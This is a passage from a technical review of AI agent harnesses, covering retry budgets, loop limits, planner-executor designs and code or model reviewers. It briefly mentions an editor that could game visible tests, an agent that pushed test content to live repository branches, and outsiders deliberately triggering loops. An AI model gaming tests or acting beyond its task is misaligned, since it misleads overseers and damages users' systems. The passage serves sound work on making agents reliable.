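After a failed attempt, the harness can show the model its failed program, or discard it and ask the original question again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared the two methods on 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the problems when it started over and 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. At 3 billion parameters, the figures were 77.8% and 73.5%. At 7 billion, they were 82.0% and 81.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

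Verma also ran a placebo, in which the model saw its failed program and a notice that it was wrong, but no test output. This did about as well as real test output, so the damage seems to come from seeing the old program. Models that saw the old program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, against 2% to 14% when they started afresh. The damage was largest for the models whose first attempts were worst. Most papers compare repair with no retry, which would have made repair by the smallest model look like a 12-point improvement.

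In Arimbur's comparison, each method got five attempts. Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh samples (79.9% against 76.8%), while Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%). Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, and Qwen3 32B did equally well with both. In both studies, the case for fresh samples is therefore strongest when the model is weak.

Arimbur and Verma reached different conclusions about which method uses fewer tokens. Arimbur found that repair used fewer for every model, but repair stopped at the first success, whereas resampling drew five samples for every problem, even after solving it. In Verma's experiment both methods stopped at the first success, and starting afresh used the fewest tokens at every size. Arimbur's methods also ran at different randomness settings, so neither the accuracy nor the token comparison isolates the value of feedback.

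Both studies used short, self-contained programs, so neither covers agents that would have to undo their edits before starting again.

### How a harness enforces the limit

Agent frameworks usually enforce a limit with a counter. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has `max_iterations`, and CrewAI has `max_iter`. OpenAI's Agents SDK has `max_turns` and raises an error when a run exceeds it. These settings count steps of the loop, and a single repair round may take many steps, so a developer who wants to allow only three repairs needs a separate counter.

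A step counter is also a poor guide to cost, because the model rereads the growing conversation at every turn. *TurnCost* (2026) found that the cost of coding runs rose with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns costs about 2.3 times as much. Many harnesses therefore add limits on money and time. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), one harness allowed 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes, and also stopped after three malformed replies in a row. The other harness in that study, OpenCode, had no built-in limit on steps or money, so only the time limit could stop it.

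Agents rarely reach some limits. *CodeClash* (2025) gave models 30 turns and $1 per editing session. Some models often ran out of turns, but almost none reached the dollar limit. Showing the agent how much of its budget is left also helps. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, agents without a running count tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing.

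A harness can also catch a stuck agent before the counter runs out by looking for repeated calls. It puts each call's tool name and arguments into a standard order and computes a hash, a short value that is always the same for the same input. If the same hash turns up a third time, say, the harness blocks the call or ends the run. This would quickly stop an airline agent that kept fetching the same reservation. It would miss an agent that reworded the same search each time, and it would wrongly stop an agent that reran its tests after each edit. Including the current state of the files in the hash prevents these wrongful stops, because the same command produces a different hash once the files have changed.

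Checks for lack of progress compare results instead of calls. The harness might track the number of failing tests and stop after several rounds without improvement. Yan and colleagues' harness stops after a set number of idle or stale episodes, warns the agent when it has used 70% of its tokens, and stops it at 90%. Progress checks should tolerate some failures. In one of Arimbur's examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave three wrong results in a row before solving the problem on the third repair, so a check that allowed only two failures of the same type would have ended the run too early.

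### Loops that no limit covers

These controls work only if they apply to the part of the program that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for a cycle that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective limit. In one example, from the open-source project Bisheng, the code calls a model and checks whether the reply contains a web search request. If it does, the code adds the request and a tool message to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when a reply contains no search request. In another project, a planner calls the model again whenever it can't parse the reply, with no cap on retries.

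Designs with separate planners, executors and reviewers need a limit for the whole request as well as one for each role. Suppose an executor may take ten turns, but a reviewer can restart it after each rejection. Every restart resets the executor's counter, so the total number of turns has no limit.

Hou and colleagues built a scanner that looks for such loops without running the agent. It translates each project's code and framework settings into a common description of loops, model calls, tool calls and limits, and links these into a graph. It searches the graph for cycles that can repeat an expensive call or keep lengthening the conversation, and checks whether each has a firm limit, which excludes any exit that depends on the model's output. A language model filters out doubtful cases, and people review the rest.

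Across 6,549 open-source agent projects, the scanner found 340 candidates. The filter reduced these to 74, and the reviewers confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. The most common causes were retries after an error (17 cases), repeated tool requests (16) and conversations between agents with no turn limit (14).

The reviewers confirmed a loop in 0.7% of the projects. This is an undercount, because two cruder methods, tried on 264 of the projects, found seven loops that the scanner had missed. The reviewers confirmed the loops by reading code, so the count doesn't show how often any of them fails to stop in practice. An outsider could trigger some of them deliberately, for example by sending a document that always causes a parsing error.

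### What to do when the budget runs out

When an agent reaches its limit, the harness can return the last version, return the best version, give up with a reason, or pass the work to a person. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured some of these choices for coding agents in *Done, But Still Working* by replaying recorded runs and scoring the code after each command with hidden tests. Using one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, they estimated the effect of a cap set at the 75th percentile of normal run lengths. When runs that hit the cap counted as failures, the cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost and lost 8 to 16 percentage points of solved tasks. When the harness instead submitted whatever code existed at the cap, the saving was the same but the loss was at most 4.3 points, because most of the lost tasks had already been solved by then.

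Returning the best version requires a trustworthy score. Liu and colleagues had one, because the rule checker counts the remaining violations. Yang and colleagues had only the agent's own tests, and about 30% of the runs that passed those tests failed the hidden ones. Submitting the last version that passed the agent's tests, rather than the final version, gained at most 0.4 points.

Both of these options suit drafts that someone will check, but not writes. If a reviewer has rejected a ticket cancellation three times, carrying out the third version would make the reviewer pointless. The harness should instead give up and report why. The tools in Kiecker and colleagues' study do this by returning an error, and Afoud and Wu's design does it by abstaining. Handing the task to a person adds a chance that it still gets done, but takes up that person's time, which none of these experiments measured.

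How many tasks a cap loses depends on whether the stopped runs were making progress. Liu and colleagues' chip agent gained about five points when its cap rose from 4 to 6, because the lower cap had interrupted fixes that were going well. In *Codoku* (2026), which used puzzles about program behaviour, 784 failed runs reached a limit while the agent was still working. Yet GPT 5.6 Sol solved only eight more of 54 cases when given twice the time, money and requests. A developer can test whether a higher cap would help by rerunning a sample of the stopped runs with twice the limit.

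Another option is to stop the agent based on evidence instead of after a fixed number of attempts. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that ends the run once the agent's tests have passed twice on the same code. In a new set of 386 runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lost 1.0 point, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a loss of more than 2 points. With a different harness, SWE-agent, it lost 2.8 points because the agent more often changed its code after the tests had passed. Runs whose tests never pass still need a cap, because the rule never ends them.

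## What is gained by separating the planner from the executor?

A retry budget limits how long an agent keeps correcting its work, but it doesn't improve the first attempt. Separating the planner from the executor should improve that attempt, because one model call plans the work and another only has to carry it out. It also adds at least one model call to every task. Whether the improvement justifies the extra calls depends largely on what the planner passes to the executor and which models fill the two roles.

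### What passes between the roles

The planner's prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) requires each step of the plan to name the exact tool, its arguments and what to do with the result, with separate instructions for success and failure. A vaguer plan could tell the airline's executor to "deal with the cancellation", which would leave every decision to the executor. The planner may not carry out any step itself. The executor follows the steps in order, but it may try another tool if a call fails, and it may work out missing values from earlier results. That freedom is useful when a search returns nothing but risky when a gate has refused a cancellation.

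*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) gives the executor less freedom. The system edits existing code according to a developer's written instruction, and all its roles run on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The planner sees the instruction and the original code but writes no code. Its plan has five fields: names copied from the visible code, the purpose of the edit, the place to make it, a list of required changes (for example, adding a `timeout` parameter to `connect()`), and constraints.

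The executor, called the editor, receives the plan and the original code. Its instructions are to make only the required changes listed in the plan, apply them literally and return only the changed fragments. A verifier then runs the real tests in a sandbox.

If a test fails, ordinary code summarizes the log. It extracts the test's name, the type of error, and the expected and actual values, assigns the failure to one of 14 types by pattern matching, and adds a suggested repair. The editor uses this summary and the original plan to try again. The planner takes no part in the repairs, so any mistake in the plan remains.

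Most of these restrictions exist only in the prompts. No code compares the edit with the plan, so if the editor rewrites more than it should, only a failing test will reveal it.

### What SAFEdit's score measures

Tarshish and colleagues tested SAFEdit on 445 editing tasks and counted a task as solved if all its tests passed after the final edit. SAFEdit solved 51.2% of the tasks on the first attempt, and the repair loop raised that to 68.6%. A single agent in a ReAct loop, with the same model, tests and limit of three iterations, solved 60.0%.

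The three iterations seem to include the first attempt, leaving two for repairs. The average was 1.8 iterations per task. If only repairs counted, it could not have exceeded 1.5, because about half the tasks needed none. The average is low mainly because so many tasks passed immediately. Tarshish and colleagues take it to mean that most failures were fixed in one correction, but the loop fixed only about 36% of the tasks that failed at first.

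The loop used the same tests that determined the score, and the editor received the expected values. It could have written code that returned the right answer only for the tested inputs, though there is no evidence that it did. The 17.4-point gain was still measured on tests whose results the editor had seen, and the gain on hidden tests might be smaller. The single agent had the same advantage, so the 8.6-point difference between the two systems is a fairer comparison.

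SAFEdit's 3.8-point lead over the best single model comes from an unfair comparison. The single-model score, 64.8%, is from *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which built the benchmark from real developer requests. It belongs to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had one attempt at each task and no test feedback. It also covers all 540 tasks, while Tarshish and colleagues dropped 95, including 40 with faulty or unstable tests. Dropping them probably made the remaining set easier. On first attempts alone, SAFEdit was 13.6 points behind, though that comparison still involves different models and tasks.

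The sample is also smaller than the 445 tasks suggest. Chi and colleagues wrote tests for 109 unique problems and translated them to fill out five languages. SAFEdit was tested on 89 tasks per language, and its lead over the single agent ranged from about five problems in Russian to about eleven in Spanish. It led in all five languages, but the problems were largely the same, so the five results aren't independent.

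SAFEdit added a planner, a literal editor and a feedback form together, and no run removed just one of them, so even the 8.6-point gain can't be credited to the planner alone. Clearer feedback could account for much of the gain, since Arimbur found that the form of the repair prompt made a large difference.

The failures hint at a drawback of fixed plans. When GPT-4.1 sorted the unsolved tasks by cause, SAFEdit's most common failure in English and Spanish was misreading the instruction. The single agent more often understood the request but implemented it badly. A planner that misreads a request and an editor that follows the plan literally through every repair would produce this pattern, although nobody checked the labels by hand. SAFEdit also needs at least three model calls per task, and five or six when it makes repairs.

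### Which model should plan and which should act?

SAFEdit used the same model throughout, while Jiang and colleagues also tested different models as planner and executor. In their benchmark, AgentCARD, they ran all 16 planner-executor combinations of Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M2.7. The tasks come from five existing benchmarks covering general tool use, medical records, financial documents, mathematics and software repair.

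The gain from mixing two models is measured against the two teams that use one of those models in both roles. A straight line between the costs and accuracies of these single-model teams gives a baseline accuracy at the mixed team's cost. A developer could expect this accuracy from sending some tasks to one single-model team and the rest to the other. The largest gain over this baseline was 44 points and the largest loss was 36.

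The gains depend heavily on the baseline. When MiniMax filled both roles, it solved only 20.2% of the software tasks, which lowers the baseline for any pair that includes it. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues use a stricter baseline, the best single-model team of any kind at the same cost. Against that baseline, the gains shrink to single digits, but the largest loss does not shrink.

| Planner → executor | Task | Accuracy | Against a mix of the two models' own teams | Against the best single-model team at that cost |
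|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → MiniMax | Software | 76.2% | +44.0 | +8.0 |
| GLM → Claude | Tool use | 79.1% | +27.8 | +6.7 |
| Claude → GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 71.9% | +16.7 | +9.4 |
| Claude → MiniMax | Medical records | 93.3% | +12.4 | +2.2 |
| MiniMax → GPT-5.4 | Software | 48.1% | −8.1 | −20.1 |
| Claude → GLM | Software | 32.0% | −36.0 | −36.2 |

Swapping the planner and executor roles between GPT-5.4 and MiniMax turns a gain of 44 points into a loss of 8. That is a large swing, so a developer has to test both directions. The paper's introduction attributes both a gain of 44 and a loss of 36 to the same two models, but the table shows that these figures belong to different pairs.

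Plans from a strong model can also lower the executor's score. GLM solved 68.0% of the software tasks when it executed its own plans, 44.0% with GPT-5.4's plans and 32.0% with Claude's. It solved 72.0% with plans from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that solved 8.1% when it filled both roles. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result, but detailed plans from strong models may have kept GLM from doing things it would have done well by itself.

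Upgrading one role at a time from a weak model to a strong one can show which role limits a team. On the financial tasks, a small Qwen model in both roles scored 28.7%. A larger executor raised the score to 60.0%, a larger planner lowered it to 20.0%, and upgrading both raised it to 57.3%. Averaged over the small and large models in the other role, upgrading the executor added 34.3 points and upgrading the planner subtracted 5.7. On medical records, upgrading the planner added 29.0 points and upgrading the executor added 3.0, probably because those questions depend mostly on choosing one correct tool call.

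The clearest benefit of mixed teams is lower cost. The executor typically cost about six times as much as the planner because it rereads the growing record at every turn. The median ratio ranged from 2.1 on medical records to 13.8 on mathematics. In one set of financial runs, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task while the executor read 239,071. A cheap executor therefore saves far more than a cheap planner. A team with Claude as planner and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, as executor solved 80.6% of the mathematics problems for about 11 cents each, while Claude in both roles solved 80.2% for $1.28 each. The lower price assumes that the developer keeps rented hardware busy with many tasks at once.

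Choosing the best of 16 pairings after seeing the scores would exaggerate the gains, so Jiang and colleagues also chose teams on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. In four of the five domains, this method picked the team that was best overall. AgentCARD shows how to fill the two roles, but every team has a planner, so the benchmark can't show whether a single agent without one would have done as well.

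### Do executors follow the plan?

An agent that receives a plan as text can still depart from it. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance with plans supplied by the developer, using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, across four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch it and validate the patch. The paper scored compliance as the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of planned phases that appear, the share that first appear in the right order, and a score that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall.

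Compared with having no plan, agents fixed more bugs with the standard plan and fewer with a poor one. Removing a phase from the plan lowered success even when the agent usually skipped that phase. Adding a sensible phase near the start, such as running the existing tests first, could also do harm if it didn't fit the way the model normally works. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced plan violations and raised success, which suggests that agents partly lose track of a plan as the conversation grows.

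In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had models write their own plans and pass them to an ordinary ReAct loop. On household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web) and software repair, only 12% to 45% of runs carried out all the planned steps in order, depending on the model. In ALFWorld, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are rough, because the program that matched actions to steps agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed just as modestly with each other. Departing from the plan also isn't always a mistake, since the agent may have learned something that made a step unnecessary.

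A further experiment compared plans given as text with plans that the harness enforces. In the enforced version, the model picks one of four planning modes, and a separate program for that mode controls the order of the work. The modes are a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search that carries out several plans and keeps the best result. The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

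| Tasks | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced, model picks the mode | Enforced, best single mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| Software repair | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchy) |
| WebArena (websites) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

A plan given as text made little difference and sometimes lowered the score, as planning also did in Afoud and Wu's tests. Enforcing the plan helped a great deal in ALFWorld and less elsewhere. Part of the search mode's lead comes from its extra attempts, but search still led by 12 to 38 points in ALFWorld, depending on the model, when the experimenters let the plain agent run three times and had the same judge pick the best run.

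Holding the executor to a fixed plan accounts for only a little of the improvement. In ALFWorld, the fixed-plan mode reached 55.6% and the hierarchy reached 84.0%, so most of the gain came from breaking up the work or trying alternatives. A judge's scores for the quality of the ALFWorld plans had almost no correlation with success.

### What the handover leaves out

Even an executor that follows its plan perfectly can fail if the plan omits a fact it needs. If the airline's planner passes on only "cancel this reservation", an executor without access to the booking date can't detect that the ticket is six days old.

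Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, study this problem mathematically. They split the chance of a wrong decision into two parts:

chance of failure = V(H) + e(H)

H is the information the deciding agent has. V(H) is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve with that information, and e(H) is the increase in that rate caused by using the information badly. More thought or a second opinion on the same reports can reduce only e(H). Reducing V(H) requires new facts from the original records.

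A report's content can matter more than its length. Suppose two specialists each know one provider's free slot, numbered 00 to 99, and a coordinator must find out whether the slots match. Each specialist may send one digit, and both report accurately. If both send the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots are still possible, and the coordinator may need ten more checks. If one sends the first digit and the other sends the second, only one slot could match, and two checks are enough to find out whether it does.

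In a small experiment with language models by Ao and colleagues, a planner that saw only the specialists' reports made the right decision in five of eight scheduling problems. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could reopen the records got all eight right after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases are very few, and the problems were built so that the reports left out important facts. But Ao and colleagues also calculated that the planner had already made the best possible use of its reports, so a review without new information could not improve its decisions.

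SAFEdit mostly avoids this loss because its editor receives the original code along with the plan. This uses more tokens than passing on the plan alone, and it gives the editor more opportunity to ignore the plan.

### When more roles only add calls

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) split the work among three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. One copy summarised the history, one chose the next action, and one corrected the proposed code without seeing the history. On 168 tasks involving everyday apps, success rose from 5.4% to 8.9% (about nine tasks to fifteen). With a compressed version of the model, it rose from 3.0% to 5.9%. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Each step took up to three model calls instead of one, and nobody tested whether using the extra calls for fresh attempts would have helped more.

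Keeping the history from the corrector was meant to stop it from repeating the agent's mistakes, and this seems to have worked on easy tasks. On the hardest tasks, the corrector lacked facts it needed, as Ao and colleagues' analysis would predict, and it sometimes invented placeholders for login tokens that the agent had obtained earlier. Neither version of the three-role system solved any of those tasks.

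AgentCARD's test of three-role teams shows the same limit with stronger models. A verifier reviewed the plan before execution and could send it back up to twice. On the tool-use tasks, the best team had GLM planning, GPT-5.4 verifying and MiniMax executing. It reached 83.8% accuracy at $0.039 per task, compared with 80.4% at $0.042 for the best pair, which had GPT-5.4 planning and MiniMax executing. The 3.4-point difference is not much larger than the margin of error. When GPT-5.4 verified its own plans for the same executor, accuracy stayed at 80.4% and the cost rose to $0.070 per task. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when GLM verified GPT-5.4's plans.

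Teams that used one model as planner, executor and verifier scored only 68.7% to 72.4%. Adding the verifier to a planner and executor that were the same model raised MiniMax's score by 3.9 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 2.0 and GLM's by 0.8. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth adding only if it would have planned better than the planner.

The best-supported reason to separate the roles is to save money by having an expensive model write the short plan and a cheap one do the long execution. This works only if the executor can use that planner's plans, which a developer has to test on the intended tasks. Separation can also raise the success rate when the harness controls how the work is divided, as in Oota and colleagues' hierarchy. If one model fills every role and the plan is only text in a prompt, the extra calls will probably help little. Any trial should include a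 single agent without a planner, given the same tests and the same budget.

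## Who should review the work: a model or a program?

A model can review an agent's work, and ordinary code can also check much of it. Most designs use both, so a developer has to decide which checks to give to each and how much power a rejection should have.

### What makes a review binding

Afoud and Wu set four conditions for a review in their VReAct design. The checker must be separate from the author of the work, though it may be the same model in a fresh call with limited input. The harness must enforce the verdict, so that the agent can't treat a rejection as advice. Each checker examines only one level of the task, such as a single step, the plan or the final answer. Each level allows a finite number of rejections, after which the agent abstains.

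Checking one level at a time shows where a fault arose. Suppose a coding agent must edit two files so that timestamps keep their time zone. If one edit doesn't apply, the executor redoes that edit. If both edits pass their own tests but break the wider test suite, the fault is in how the plan combines them, so the harness returns the work to the planner.

At each level, a gate runs first, and the judge reviews only what passes. In Afoud and Wu's test system, eleven gates checked the plan for faults such as duplicate subtasks or tools that don't exist. Seven more checked the answer for faults such as an empty reply or a date when the answer should be a person. The plan judge then decided whether the steps would answer the question if they all succeeded, and the answer judge decided whether the evidence supported the answer.

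*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds the rule that a model's approval can never overturn a rejection by code. Work must then pass both the code's check and the model's review, which catches more faults but also means that good work is rejected if either one wrongly fails it.

### What the VReAct pilot found

Afoud and Wu tested part of the design on five questions, each requiring four linked lookups among twenty paragraphs. Every role used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The table covers all 47 runs.

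| Agent | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReAct | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ReAct with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates, no planner | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, a planner and judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two agents without gates never answered in the ten runs that Afoud and Wu could score, all of which reached the 12-step cap. In ten more runs without a cap, they repeatedly called the same tool until the model provider cut them off. The agent with gates but no planner answered in eight of ten runs and abstained in the other two.

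This evidence is weaker than it seems. The second pass over the questions reproduced the first exactly, so eight out of ten means four questions out of five. Afoud and Wu also report an exact repeat for the agent with gates and a planner, but two identical passes can't produce its total of one right answer, so there must be an error somewhere. The guard against repeated calls may have stopped the looping.

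Gates rejected work 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that then passed. Judges rejected work three times, and one of those rejections led to a correction. Gates therefore accounted for eight of the nine corrections, and their checks needed no model calls, although the retries still used steps. The judge's one correction came after it noticed that the executor had submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote a three-line gate for this error. They suggest running a judge while building a system and writing a gate for each error it repeatedly catches.

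The pilot was a poor test of judges, because no agent in it gave a confident wrong answer. In informal runs with larger models, agents did give such answers, and the answer judge rejected some that had passed every gate. For some of the rejected answers, the evidence was about a different person, and for others the agent had guessed a plausible name.

Planning made the results much worse. Runs that carried out a plan were right in 1 of 12 cases, compared with 12 of 15 for runs without one, and they averaged 15.6 steps instead of 10.9. In five of those 15 runs, the plan judge rejected every plan, so the harness gave the executor the whole question. The judge kept objecting that the plan didn't guarantee what a search would find, though no plan can guarantee that.

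Afoud and Wu's main explanation is that planning split the step budget too finely. Twelve steps divided among four subtasks leave three each, just enough to search, read and answer, but not to reword a failed search. Early mistakes also affected later steps in the plan, as in the Sebastian Cabot question. The first explanation is plausible, but they report no runs with a larger budget per subtask, which would have tested it.

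### What code cannot express

Code can check only part of some rules. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates. Deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement, and a program that only looked for the word "conflict" would approve disclosures that nobody had assessed. The opposite mistake, asking a model to compare the dates, mostly wastes a model call.

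Models are unreliable at telling conditions that code can check from conditions that need judgement. Rhodes had four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, classify 832 conditions. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. But of 231 conditions taken from the EU AI Act and guidance for American brokers, GPT-4o classified 41 as checkable by code, and Llama classified 145 that way. On the rules for a credit agent, all four models tended to assign too many conditions to code. GPT-4o did this with 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, and a newer reasoning model did it with 92%. The reference labels also came from a model, so these rates are approximate.

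Even when code can express a rule, someone has to think of it. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), which planted faults in agents' runs, eight rules caught every fault of four types and none of the faults of two other types. The experimenters then added a rule requiring certain tool calls in a set order. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent used the wrong tool and flagged none of the clean runs prepared for the test. But it flagged 27 of 47 runs by actual agents that the benchmark's own checker had passed, presumably because the calls could be made in more than one acceptable order.

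Coded checks work very well when they match the failures that occur. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), checks followed by targeted repairs raised success on 120 tasks from 52% to 73%, fixing 25 failed runs without breaking any successful ones. The experimenters had written the checks after studying failures in the same runs, so some success was to be expected. But the unchanged checks also caught all 110 failures by a different model on the same tasks. They flagged none of that model's ten successes, though ten is too few to rule out a substantial false-alarm rate.

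### What a model judge needs to see

A model judge is of little use unless it sees the relevant evidence. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested this with agents that order drugs and tests through a simulated hospital records system. Each of 416 copies of correct runs contained one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models judged the originals and the copies separately.

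The detection score in the table is the share of faulty copies that the judges flagged minus the share of matching originals they flagged. A judge that flags everything therefore scores zero. These figures are for judges that were told to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Score, fault left the final answer unchanged | Score, fault changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
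| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the records returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Without the tool calls and records, the judges flagged over half of the correct runs and could not pick out the faulty ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning made them worse at noticing misreported values, perhaps because it made the wrong value sound plausible. The airline's reviewer would face the same risk if it read the customer's story about buying the ticket last night.

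MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model tuned for medicine, did worse as a judge than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss dangerous overdoses.

Code can also miss how an agent reached its result. The benchmark's own grading program accepted all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check. Together, the model judges and a stricter rule checker with access to the full records caught 97% of the planted errors. However, Ghafouri had used the strict rules to select the correct runs in the first place, so the experiment can't show how often those rules would reject good work.

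Stronger judges also make mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that they sometimes accept partial evidence as full proof or invent requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks, so a second judge from another developer could catch many of the first one's mistakes.

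A second judge won't help if both judges rely on the same bad information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge helps most when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. The paper cites a test on payments in which a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

### Reviewers that can look but not change anything

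A reviewer can get fresh evidence by inspecting the result itself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, gave a separate critic access to the agent's live workspace. The critic could run its own checks, but it had no permission to alter the finished work. It reported its findings to the agent, which made the repairs. The experiment compared 17 ways of checking work, using seven coding models and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

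Four versions of the critic raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on software repair. Costs rose by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on software repair. When the harness instead rejected the agent's first claim that it was finished and prompted it to keep working, success rose by 2.1 to 6.2 points and costs by 48% to 76%.

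The critic was cheap partly because it ran on an inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus. None of the seven agents used that model, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a fresh look from that of a different model. In one case, an agent had rewritten a COBOL program in Python and was satisfied with its own tests. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program printed a minus sign where the original format had no room for one.

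Additional rounds of review brought diminishing gains. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate was 62.7% with one round, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. With four critics reporting at the same time, it was 65.8%, at a total cost 19% lower than that of four rounds.

Without the ban on changes, a critic could also accidentally damage the work while checking it. When one agent rechecked its own deployment, it pushed test content to the live branches of a repository and left it there. That run failed the task, while the ordinary run without the recheck passed.

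*From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instructed its critic to "only read; change nothing" and ran it in a copy of the environment. The copy is the stronger protection, since a model can ignore an instruction. *VeriCUA* (2026) instead gives its reviewer model a fixed set of permitted reads. The model chooses what to check and can combine these reads into small programs that determine the result. For the airline, such a program might fetch the reservation and test whether its status is still "confirmed".

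### One reviewer or several?

A common recommendation is to give each reviewer only part of the checklist. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) tested this on 300 synthetic credit memos. One reviewer checked each memo against six requirements, such as whether the stated income was the same throughout. A team of three reviewers, all on the same model, checked two requirements each. Because a program had written the memos and planted the errors, Liu could measure misses and false alarms separately.

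As a control, the single reviewer also checked the whole list three times, making as many calls as the team. Each cell in the table shows the share of defects missed, then the share of sound items wrongly flagged.

| Model | One reviewer | Team of three | One reviewer sampled three times, majority | One reviewer sampled three times, any flag counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 38.7% / 16.0% | 26.7% / 25.4% | 41.1% / 14.0% | 14.6% / 35.1% |
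| Qwen3.5 27B | 20.8% / 4.7% | 16.6% / 7.6% | 16.0% / 4.8% | 4.4% / 17.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.5% / 1.3% | 12.3% / 2.5% | 15.7% / 0.3% | 7.1% / 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6% / 0.0% | 0.9% / 1.3% | 0.3% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.1% |

With three models, the team missed fewer defects but raised more false alarms. With Sonnet 5.5, there was almost no room for improvement, so the team only added false alarms. The team used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as one reviewer, and the repeated single reviewer used about three times as many.

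Many of the team's false alarms occurred because reviewers didn't know what the others were checking. For example, the reviewer responsible for consistent income flagged a sentence that added a housing allowance, which another reviewer's requirement covered. When each reviewer could see the other four requirements, false alarms fell from 1.3% to 0.3% on Sonnet 5.5 and from 2.5% to 1.3% on Haiku 5.5, but did not reliably fall on the two Qwen models.

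Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common defects are. If p is the share of items with a defect, the team is better than one reviewer when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (ΔF / ΔH) × (1 − p) / p

where ΔF is the rise in the false-alarm rate and ΔH is the rise in the share of defects caught. For Haiku 5.5, ΔF/ΔH is about 0.22. If 2% of items have a defect, a miss must cost at least 0.22 × 49, or about 11 times as much as a false alarm. At that defect rate, one of the two ways of repeating the single reviewer always had a lower expected cost than the team, whichever cost ratio Liu tried.

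The memos were short, and 37% of the items had a defect, far more than in practice. In the main test, the models also ran without extended reasoning and under an instruction to decide each requirement once. Without that instruction, the team did clearly worse than one reviewer on Qwen3.5 27B and Sonnet 5.5 when misses and false alarms counted equally.

### When a warning improves the outcome

An accurate warning is useful only if acting on it improves the result. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict whether a run in progress would fail. The critic ranked failing cases above successful ones 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

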